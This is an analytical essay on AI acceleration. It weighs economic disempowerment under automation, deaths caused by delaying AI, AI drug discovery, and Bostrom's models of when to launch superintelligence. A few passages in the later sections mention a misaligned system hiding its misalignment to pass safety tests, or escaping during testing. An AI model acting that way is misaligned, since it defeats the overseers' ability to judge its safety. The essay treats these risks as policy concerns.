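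Barnett and colleagues calculate that if full automation made the US economy and its tax revenue ten times larger, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. A rough check supports the figure. The federal government collects about $5 trillion a year and spends about $7 trillion. Ten times the revenue, minus current spending, would leave about $43 trillion, or nearly $160,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults. But the calculation assumes that tax revenue would grow with the economy, which is doubtful because most federal revenue now comes from taxes on income and payrolls, and therefore largely from wages. If wages collapse, governments will have to find most of the money elsewhere.

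The economist Alex Tabarrok also thinks people are too quick to treat less work as a misfortune. In an interview reported by Lichtenberg (2026), he said that it could mean a shorter working week, a longer retirement or more holidays. A 40% fall in total working hours could leave four workers in ten without a job, or it could let everyone work three days instead of five. The outcome depends on who does the remaining work and who receives the income, which technology alone does not determine.

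Some economists doubt that human labour will lose nearly all its value. In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports the economist's argument that many jobs will not be worth automating. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of concerts, where audiences pay partly to see human performers. If such work remained common, people would depend less on dividends and welfare. But Barnett and colleagues cannot rely on this, because they expect machines to take over virtually every job.

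### Who would own the machines

Barnett and colleagues think even small investments will probably be enough for a comfortable life, because full automation will make capital so productive. Most families own something, such as a home or a retirement fund. They admit that people with almost nothing might live "dreary lives" or even starve, but think this risk is quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

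Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, are less confident about ownership. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the country holds about half of its wealth in housing, and ordinary houses don't help produce robots or energy.

They also explain why the gap could keep widening. Until now, labour has limited the returns to capital, since a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich invested more, each new machine earned less than the last and workers' wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers themselves remove this limit, and nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital. Wealthy people also tend to save more, and they can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors.

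A calculation shows what is right in each position. If a family has $10,000 in shares that grow by 30% a year, it will have about $138,000 after ten years, while a family with no shares will gain nothing from that growth. If a billionaire's $1 billion fortune grows by 35% a year, it will reach about $20 billion. The family with shares is much better off, although the billionaire has gone from 100,000 times as rich as that family to about 146,000 times.

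Competition between AI companies will also affect how the gains are shared. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the owners of AI receive about an eighth of total output if their profit margins stay constant. Their share rises to about a quarter if their pricing power increases as other businesses come to depend on them, and approaches half if AI also accounts for a growing part of production.

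Taxes could spread this income, and Trammell and Patel think that while democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier in some ways, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage them to work hard. But owners can move capital abroad much more easily than workers can move themselves. When investments earn 5% a year, an owner who sends all new investment to a country with lower taxes needs almost a decade to have twice as much there as at home. At 100%, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a tax on capital coordinated across the world could keep inequality within limits, and they are not optimistic about getting one.

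### Citizens whose labour nobody needs

Redistribution also depends on governments wanting to carry it out. Barnett and colleagues argue that the rich could not prevent it, since they have failed to prevent progressive taxes and large welfare programmes. This is good evidence about countries where most people work, but *Water Above the Ocean* questions whether the pattern will hold once most people no longer do, for reasons that determinists should take seriously.

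The writer believes that how a society produces things largely determines what kind of society it is. For example, rice growers need shared irrigation, so they must cooperate more than wheat growers do. Countries with abundant oil often have governments that care more about controlling the oil than about treating people well. By the same logic, a government that does not need its citizens' labour has less reason to serve them. Good lives for everyone would then depend on either the kindness of rulers or the power of people who produce nothing of economic value, and the writer thinks neither can be relied on.

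*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and several colleagues, describes how rulers depend on their citizens. States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers reasons to educate them and eventually grant them political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the security forces, so rulers would lose several of these reasons at once.

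This weakens the comparison with child labour. Children stopped working while their parents still had wages and, increasingly, votes, and while employers and armies wanted educated recruits. Under full automation, adults would be in the children's position, and it is unclear who would take the parents' place. Pensioners are a better example for Barnett and colleagues, because governments support them generously even though they no longer work. But pensioners vote, and younger workers support paying pensions partly because they expect to need them too.

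Welfare payments can also make the imbalance worse. If the government taxed a few AI companies instead of its citizens and paid everyone an income, it would no longer need its citizens' money, and they would depend on it for theirs. Workers can put pressure on the state by going on strike, but people who live on benefits have nothing comparable to withhold, and the state can stop their payments.

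Barnett and colleagues offer Qatar as a glimpse of a good automated future. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, while citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. Qatar shows that a government can treat its citizens very generously without needing much of their labour. But Qataris cannot vote out their ruler, and the migrants who do most of the work are not eligible for most of the benefits. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives the more encouraging example of Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a public investment fund, which plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil, so its success may depend on having had good institutions first.

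Democracy may depend on the value of labour. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, notes that democracy was rare for most of history and suggests that automation could reverse the conditions that helped it spread. Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power because others need them or because they could do serious damage. AI might spread the ability to do damage more widely, and they hope that societies could find a safe way to keep power distributed, much as people who no longer do physical work can go to the gym. This is not very reassuring, because if enough people could threaten serious destruction to make a government listen, some of them would probably carry it out, and the government would have a strong reason to use AI to disarm everyone.

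Voting looks like a better safeguard, but it works only if officials and soldiers respect election results, and an automated army would obey whoever controlled it. Human votes would also count for less if governments let robots vote, as in the scenario of a lawful robot takeover. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on voting as a safeguard, predicting that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI.

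These dangers affect how soon we should want advanced AI to arrive, because some protections have to be in place before people lose their bargaining power. *Position* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper exaggerates when it says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its advice about timing does not depend on that claim. Citizens can demand a share of AI profits much more effectively while the economy still depends on their work.

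*Water Above the Ocean* does not call for stopping AI. It gives decent odds of a good future, raises concern about the children who will die if progress slows, and supports getting self-driving cars on the road sooner. But going faster leaves less time to prepare. The speed may be worth that, it says, but Barnett and colleagues should argue that it is rather than "pretend that they're helplessly caught in the current".

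## How many deaths a delay would cost

Accelerationists who think speed is worth the danger usually point to the people who will die if AI is delayed. Andreessen, who makes this argument most harshly, thinks AI could eliminate scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire in war, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" a "form of murder".

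Andreessen gives no numbers, but Matthew Barnett estimated the deaths in a debate about pausing AI. He supposed that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. About 63 million people die each year, and the number should reach about 74 million by 2035. Barnett took 68 million as the average and assumed that AI-enabled medicine could have saved all of them. On these assumptions, the pause would lead to 680 million preventable deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, and lower the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point.

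Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. The lower figure is better supported, since a billion deaths in ten years would mean 100 million a year.

The argument relies on four assumptions:

- Advanced AI would prevent most deaths.
- If AI arrives a year later, the cures also arrive a year later.
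- Existing AI would not supply the same cures in the meantime.
- Failing to bring people a cure is morally like causing their deaths.

Andreessen calls deaths from a delay murder, so his argument depends on the last assumption in full. Barnett's argument requires only the weaker claim that a death from disease counts as much as a death caused by AI.

### The break-even point

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, out of a population of 8.2 billion. Let D be the length of a delay in years and s the share of deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. The delay costs D × s × 62 million lives. If it also lowers the chance of human extinction by Δp, it saves Δp × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when:

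Δp = D × s × 62 million / 8.2 billion

If every death is avoidable, Δp for a one-year delay is 0.0076, or 0.76 percentage points. The delay then saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it reduces the risk of extinction from, say, 5% to below 4.24%. If only half of the deaths are avoidable, any reduction above 0.38 points is enough.

| Length of delay | Cut in extinction risk needed if all deaths are avoidable | Cut needed if half are avoidable |
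|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.38 points | 0.19 points |
| 1 year | 0.76 points | 0.38 points |
| 2 years | 1.5 points | 0.76 points |
| 5 years | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 years | 7.6 points | 3.8 points |

Barnett gives two judgements that fit this table. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten points, which would save 820 million lives on average and lose 62 million. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point, which would save 82 million and lose 620 million. Many supporters of a pause could agree with both judgements. But the first delay cuts the risk by ten points per year of delay and the second by a tenth of a point, so a person can accept both judgements and still be undecided about a delay that cuts it by one point per year.

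Barnett's opponent in the earlier debate accepted that a pause would do more harm than good if it reduced the risk by less than about one percentage point for each year of delay and if future people were given no weight. But he expected a notably larger reduction. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly change it. They disagree mainly about how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, which is a question about AI research rather than medicine.

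The table slightly overstates how many deaths a delay would cause, because it counts lives AI would save even in cases where AI causes extinction. If there is a 20% chance of extinction even after a delay, the delay causes these deaths only in the other 80% of cases, and the break-even point for one year falls to about 0.6 percentage points. The table also counts all deaths equally regardless of age and leaves out future generations. Bostrom's models handle age and quality of life in more detail, but giving weight to future generations changes the result far more.

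### Which deaths AI could prevent

An essay on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, makes the optimistic case for medicine. Only tens of thousands of top scientists now work on biomedical problems, and nobody is working on many useful questions. If AI systems could do everything these scientists do, there could soon be hundreds of millions of researchers better than any human. Anyone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then expect a good chance of one within years of such AI. The author has grandparents in their nineties and thinks faster AI may be their best hope of living more than a few years longer. The author still wants AI to slow down, because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seems too high.

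More research would not prevent every death. In a comment on Barnett's essay, Charlie Guthmann points out that most people already know they should avoid smoking, heavy drinking and obesity, but many don't manage to. Better drugs may help with some of these problems, as the new weight-loss drugs do, but others depend on habits and incentives. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence adds that people still die of curable diseases because they cannot pay for the cures. About five million children under five die each year, many from causes that rich countries have nearly eliminated.

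These child deaths show that discovering a treatment is not enough to save lives. If governments and companies do not deliver cheap existing treatments to these children, the benefits of more capable AI will not automatically reach them either. The deaths count only partly against Barnett's argument, because he expects AI to make poor countries richer as well as improve medicine.

The comparison also depends on how much longer people live when a death is prevented. Most people die of the diseases of old age, and someone whom doctors cure of cancer at 80 may die of heart disease at 85. Suppose that AI-enabled medicine would give each person who would have died another five years, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from everyone alive. A one-year delay would then lose 310 million years of life and extinction would lose 328 billion, so the delay would break even if it cut the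 risk of extinction by just under 0.1 percentage points. If AI could stop or reverse ageing, people who died because of the delay would lose as much life as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.76. Barnett assumes that AI will greatly extend human life when he compares deaths from old age with deaths in war, so his total depends on progress against ageing itself, not just on better treatments for particular diseases.

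### Lags and bottlenecks

Even a perfect drug has to be tested in trials, manufactured and distributed to clinics. Guthmann says that approval takes at least about seven years, so if sufficiently capable AI arrived in 2030, it would have little effect on the drugs people take until the early 2040s. He adds that a shortage of ideas doesn't usually hold medicine up. Drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1, now famous for weight loss, were in development for about half a century.

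A delay to AI would still do harm. Suppose AI arrives in 2030 and its cures reach patients ten years later, in 2040. If a pause moves AI to 2031, the cures arrive in 2041. A patient who dies in 2032 would have died either way, but one who dies in 2040 might have lived without the pause. The pause therefore causes a year of avoidable deaths, but they occur ten years after it.

The gradual arrival of cures would not reduce the number of deaths from a delay either. Suppose AI prevents a tenth of all deaths in its first year of use, two tenths in the second, and so on until it prevents them all in the tenth. A one-year delay would then add 6.2 million deaths in each of those ten years, again 62 million in total.

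A delay causes no extra deaths only if something unrelated to when AI arrives holds the cures back. Suppose hospitals and drug factories could not deliver the new treatments before 2045, whether the drugs were ready in 2040 or 2041. The one-year pause would then cause no extra deaths, and neither would a five-year pause. In a longer pause, only the time beyond the fifth year would add deaths.

Trials can be either a lag or a bottleneck. The time needed to watch patients is a lag because it starts only when a drug is ready, so a three-year trial of a drug that arrives a year late also ends a year late. A shortage of trial sites is a bottleneck if it would exist with or without the delay. When more good drugs are waiting than doctors can test, inventing the next hundred a year sooner only makes the queue longer, unless some of them are good enough to be tested first.

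Accelerationists can reply that AI would remove the bottlenecks too. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence noted that scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, but the vaccines still needed human trials, manufacture and distribution. Someone else answered that AI equivalent to 100 million highly competent remote workers could have planned every step of manufacturing and transport, trained new staff and guided them in real time. AI might also find reliable ways to test a drug without human trials, or design robots to build the factories.

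In that case, those factories would open sooner if AI came sooner, and delaying AI would again lead to more deaths. This defence of a pause therefore works only if there is a bottleneck that AI would not remove, such as a legislature that takes years to change its rules or a public that distrusts the new treatments. A government could also use a one-year pause to build trial networks and collect medical data, which might shorten the wait afterwards and so recover some or all of the year.

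### What AI has done for drugs so far

Companies test new drugs in three stages. Phase 1 checks a drug's safety in a small group, Phase 2 gives the first indication of whether it works in patients, and Phase 3 tests it in hundreds or thousands of people. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites an analysis from the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology that counted 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials and 60 that had finished Phase 1. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), last checked on 18 November, none had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

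AI has clearly made early drug development faster. Santoro (2026) reports that Insilico Medicine went from choosing a biological target to having a drug ready for safety tests in about eighteen months, for roughly $2.6 million. The same work traditionally took four to six years. But *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the whole process from target to approval at 10 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical development. Saving three or four years at the start is valuable but leaves most of the wait in place.

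AI-discovered drugs have a mixed record in trials so far. *Redefining drug discovery* cites a study in which 21 of 24 early AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. Their success rate in Phase 2 was about 40%, which is typical. Santoro reports that consultants at Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI roughly doubles a drug's overall chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%. They assume that AI-discovered drugs will do no better than others in Phase 3.

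Santoro explains the pattern by separating two ways drugs fail. A molecule can be faulty, for example by being toxic or not binding to its target. That is mostly a problem of chemistry and physics, with firm rules and plenty of data, and AI is good at it. Or the molecule can work as designed and still not help, because its target did not drive the disease. AI cannot learn the biology from existing data if nobody has collected the right data.

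Even the success in Phase 1 is open to dispute. With only 24 drugs, chance alone means the true success rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 96%. That whole range is above the historical average, but the drugs were not a random sample. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports the objection that most AI programmes chose well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems were less likely. The choice of easy projects may explain some of the success.

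The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported in June that it beat a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But zasocitinib is a doubtful example of AI discovery, because its inventors at Nimbus used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. Psoriasis is also rarely fatal, so approval would matter more as a sign of progress than for the deaths it prevented.

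Rentosertib, from Insilico, is a better example. AI helped the company both choose the drug's target and design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. It improved lung function in a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, and PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reports that it is moving into a 52-week Phase 3 trial in China. Other companies have had less success. Recursion dropped its lead AI-discovered drug, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after disappointing results. Verge Genomics' treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, never got past Phase 1.

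The AI-discovered drugs now in late trials came from methods that are several years old, so their results are weak evidence about what current systems can find. They are better evidence about how long it takes to learn whether a drug works. In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof soon after an AI system writes it, and if the proof fails, the system can try again at once. AI has therefore been able to settle famous open problems in mathematics before any AI-discovered drug has been approved. A more intelligent system might choose better targets and need fewer attempts, but a trial would still have to follow patients for a year to learn whether their lungs had stopped deteriorating over that time.

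This slowness affects research on ageing most. Proving directly that a drug adds twenty years to human life would take decades. Researchers could instead measure changes in the body that predict a longer life, but they would first need to know which changes do. Accelerationists who expect AI to defeat ageing soon must also expect it to identify those changes.

### Whether medicine needs general AI

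Many proposed pauses would apply only to general-purpose models more powerful than existing ones. Doctors and scientists could keep using the models they have, and companies could keep improving specialised tools. A columnist who replied to Andreessen in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. If specialised and existing AI can deliver the cures, a pause on general AI would cause far fewer deaths.

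Guy Raveh defends this possibility in a comment on Barnett's essay. He thinks most of AI's scientific advances have come from biological tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, rather than from the language models that cause most of the worry, so developers could speed up the useful tools and slow down the dangerous ones. Guthmann adds that good basic care in poor countries may not require AI much more capable than what exists now.

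Barnett disagrees, because he expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many jobs. Medicine, in his view, depends on the rest of the economy. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, since the scanners needed industries that did not yet exist, including large plants for liquefying helium. Better medical AI alone would, in his view, similarly fail to cure cancer or reverse ageing. He also thinks nobody can keep the benefits of general agents while removing the danger, because the same broad abilities produce both.

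The MRI example is a good argument that medical research is not enough. But it also counts against quick benefits from general AI, because people or robots would still have to build the industries that new medical technology needs, as MRI needs helium plants. If building them takes twenty years, the lag is longer. As before, this means the deaths caused by a delay would come later, but they would still happen unless the building would have proceeded at the same speed anyway.

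Barnett's claim that usefulness and danger are inseparable is too strong. An AI system can be very good at planning drug trials without unrestricted internet access, control over money or permission to train its successor. Developers can separate some of the abilities that make an agent useful from those that would let it escape control, but probably not all, since an agent that runs a whole research programme needs to plan, use tools and work for long periods without supervision.

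Specialised AI also has dangers. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence warned that a system as good at writing virus genomes as GPT-4 was at language would threaten civilisation. A pause on general agents would not remove that risk, and speeding up every biological tool could increase it.

The drugs now in trials show that narrower tools can find promising treatments, but not that those tools can prevent most deaths. If specialised and existing AI would supply a third of the benefits during a pause, a year's delay to general AI would break even at about 0.5 points instead of 0.76. If Barnett is right that they would supply almost none, the break-even point would stay near 0.76.

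### Killing and failing to save

Someone who supports a pause may foresee that people will die of diseases that faster AI progress could have cured. Calling this murder ignores the person's purpose, since murder ordinarily involves an intention to kill or something close to it. A legislator who votes for a pause to prevent human extinction does not want the patients to die. The vote could still be a terrible mistake, as a regulator's decision to hold back a good vaccine can be.

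Andreessen's word is wrong, but his comparison needs a fuller answer. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, say it is not. Many others think killing someone needs a much stronger justification than failing to save them. If these others are right, and a pause only fails to save people, the deaths it allows should count for less than deaths an AI company causes.

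Defenders of faster AI reply that a legal pause forcibly stops people from helping, rather than merely failing to help. They compare it to holding a gun to a surgeon's head in the middle of an operation to stop her from saving the patient.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses similar examples as "safety net" cases. Someone jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The enemy does not push anyone, but most people would say he kills the jumper. In another case, a man learns that his accountant, because of a misunderstanding, is about to donate a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a poor village. The man phones to stop the payment. People die who would have lived, but he seems only to let them die.

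The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains the difference partly by who provided the help. In his view, a person who withdraws help merely allows harm if they provided the help themselves and it either needs their continued effort or has not yet begun to work. By this standard, an AI company that stops developing its own unfinished model merely allows deaths, even if the model would have cured cancer, so Andreessen's charge does not apply to it.

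A government that forbids the company to continue is in a weaker position, because it doesn't own the model. Matthew Hanser classes such cases separately, as preventing people from being saved. He considers this generally equivalent, morally, to allowing harm, but worse when the resources the victims need don't belong to whoever prevents the rescue. On this view, accelerationists are right that a legal ban on a useful technology needs a better justification than an individual's decision not to work on it, but a good enough justification may still exist.

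McMahan also describes a firefighter who moves the net from under one falling person to catch five others. Hardly anyone would call the firefighter a murderer. Supporters of a pause think they are in a similar position, because they expect a pause to save more people than would die because of the delay. If they have the numbers wrong, they are moving the net away from the larger group, so whether the comparison supports a pause depends on the break-even calculation.

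The distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to AI developers as well. If a company releases a misaligned system that kills people, the company has at least helped cause their deaths, and most victims never agreed to the risk. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence made this point about a popular analogy in which engineers warn that an aeroplane has a 10% chance of crashing. Some people might accept those odds for a flight to a world without disease or poverty, but AI developers would be putting everyone on board.

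Anyone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one should therefore adjust the calculation in favour of caution. If a death caused by AI counts twice as much as a death from a disease that a pause leaves uncured, the break-even point for a one-year delay falls from 0.76 to 0.38 points. For consequentialists, it stays at 0.76. It also stays there for anyone who accepts Andreessen's view that deaths from a pause are as bad as killings, because deaths from an AI disaster would be killings too.

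## When to launch superintelligence if only people alive today count

Comparing deaths from disease with the risk of extinction shows whether a given delay is worthwhile, but not how long a delay would be best. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom looks for the best length by counting the years of life that people alive today could gain or lose.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to operating on a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery, she might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of dying that adds up. Bypass surgery could kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Some critics of AI development instead compare launching superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because a person who declines to play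 roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die of something if medicine stays as it is.

### Launching now or never

The paper's simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

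(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If ageing could not be solved and superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33%. The limit would then rise to 67% if each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now.

The 97% figure is the risk at which launching superintelligence now and never launching it give the same life expectancy. A person would have a 97% chance of dying at once and a 3% chance of a very long life, which averages out to the 40 years they could already expect. If waiting would make the launch safer, though, launching at anything near 97% risk could be a terrible choice even for someone who cared only about life expectancy. When a commenter on the forum version wrote that such a risk was acceptable under the model, Bostrom replied that calling it "acceptable" could be highly misleading because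 the model leaves out many important factors.

The calculation also assumes that nothing worse than death can happen. Some commenters worried about permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97% to just under 49%.

### How long to wait

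The paper's other models allow for waiting. People die during a delay, but researchers can use the time to make the launch safer. Let m0 be the mortality hazard, or chance of dying per year, before the launch, and m1 the hazard after a successful one. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m1 at 1/1,400. Let p be the risk of extinction if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Putting off the launch by a short time dt changes a person's expected years of life in three ways:

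- The person can expect dt more years of life before the launch.
- The risk falls by r × p × dt. A successful launch is worth 1/m1 years, so this adds r × p × dt / m1 years.
- The person may die before the launch, with probability m0 × dt, and so lose the (1 − p) / m1 years they could have expected from it.

Dividing by dt, waiting is worthwhile as long as:

1 + r × p / m1 > m0 × (1 − p) / m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives:

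p > (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The best moment to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r). If the risk starts at p0, the wait in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

This matches the formula in the paper's appendix. If the risk is already below the threshold, the best wait is zero.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by 1% a year, so that after one year it is 49.5%. The threshold is 69%, and launching at once is best. Waiting a year would make success half a percentage point more likely, but 2.5% of people would die and lose an even chance of a very long life, which is equivalent to losing 1.25 points. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is 19%, and reaching it takes 9.4 years. If it halves the risk every year, the threshold is 3.4%, and the wait is 3.9 years. (In the formula r is a continuous rate, so a yearly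 fall of 10% means an r of 0.105 and a fall of 50% means an r of 0.693.)

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

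At a 50% initial risk, the wait in the table is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. This is because waiting achieves little when research is slow, and very fast research soon removes most of the risk.

Many of these waits are too short because the model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 205 million deaths in the first year. Only 0.76% of the world's population actually dies each year. The average person has 40 years left because most deaths come late in life, after decades at low risk. The threshold formula also works with the real death rate in place of m0. If that rate stayed at 0.76%, the best wait with a risk falling by 10% a year would be about 20 years instead of 9.4 if the risk started at 50%, and 11 years instead of eight months if it started at 20%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the right waits are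 somewhat shorter than these, but still much longer than those in the table.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their lives. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launching when the initial risk is 50%. Each row also includes the features from the rows above it.

| | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
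|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% yearly discount | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| With life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| With moderate risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

A discount rate reflects how much less people care about a benefit the further away it is in time. At 3% a year, a year of life 24 years from now counts about half as much as this year. On its own, discounting favours a later launch, because it reduces the value of distant centuries much more than that of the next few decades. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years and the 40 years about 18, so a successful launch is worth less than twice as much as an ordinary life. With this discount, the limit in the now-or-never model falls from 97% to 44%.

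Better lives after the launch favour going sooner, but people have to survive to enjoy them, so they should still wait if waiting improves their chance of surviving. With a 3% annual discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, someone who would face a 50% risk of death from an immediate launch should wait 3.6 years, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. Better lives can also make discounting favour an earlier launch rather than a later one, since impatient people want the improvement soon.

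Risk aversion usually favours a later launch. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die. Drawing on estimates from health economics, he values a life of X good years at X^0.74, so doubling a life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. Without discounting, a person with 40 years left would take the coin flip only if winning left them with more than 102 years.

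Even with all three features included, the best plan accepts a fairly high risk of extinction. If research reduces a 50% risk by 1% a year, the best plan is to wait 4.4 years and then launch at a 48% risk. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the risk at launch is 21%.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study that system and use its abilities in their research. He expects it to slow down later as they run out of easier problems. He therefore separates the time until AGI is possible from any pause between that point and full deployment.

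In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research reduces the risk by 5% a year until it arrives. During a pause after that, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% from then on. If the risk is 50% today, it will be 39% when AGI arrives and 20% after a pause of 1.3 years. Another five years would reduce it only to 16%, so the best pause is 1.3 years.

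If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would give up five years of slow early research to reach the productive stage sooner, but the risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%. With a higher initial risk of 80%, the best launch date in the same scenario is 2.2 years after AGI would have arrived by default.

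The paper offers these rates of progress as illustrations and gives no measurements to support them. There is less reason to hurry towards AGI if the early years of research are more productive than the scenario assumes, for example because researchers need time to invent the tests they will later use. The model also places all the danger at launch, but a system that could escape or cause harm during testing would be dangerous before then.

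A pause of 1.3 years may not be possible either. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead. A pause longer than that lead would need agreement among rivals or government action, and he lists many ways in which a badly run pause could backfire.

Conditions during the pause could also change the best launch date. If near-AGI systems helped people make biological weapons or set off a major war, the rising death rate would be a reason to launch sooner. A treatment for ageing that arrived before superintelligence would be a reason to wait. Bostrom thinks that if doctors were about to reduce the rate of age-related decline by 90%, a launch in 50 years might make sense, since most people could expect to live long enough to benefit.

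### Letting tests decide

Developers will not know a system's true risk, but they can test the system. In another model, Bostrom supposes that the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Leaving aside the progress made before the test, a single pass lowers the average estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, while a single failure raises it to about 80%.

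When developers can test a system, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. Tests can make the launch earlier or later. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, where AGI is already available, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the average risk, because developers no longer make safe systems wait as long as dangerous ones.

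These benefits depend on accurate tests and on people who will act on bad results. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. If dangerous systems can recognise a test and behave well during it, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety than it is in the model.

### Priority for the worst off

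People differ in how long they can wait. A healthy 20-year-old loses little if the launch comes ten years later, but a 90-year-old would probably die before it. Someone living in poverty or constant pain also has less to lose from a failed launch. Prioritarianism is the moral view that benefits matter more when they go to the badly off. Bostrom concludes that the best launch date is earlier under this view, because the interests of these people count for more.

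The best launch date depends on who counts as badly off. If a full life is about 70 years and later years add little, the old have already had their share and a young person could lose most of theirs, so the best date would be considerably later. Bostrom doubts this view because he suspects people associate extra years with illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

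The case for hurrying on behalf of the poor also depends on treatments for ageing reaching them promptly. That is doubtful, since many of their children still don't get cheap medicines that already exist.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

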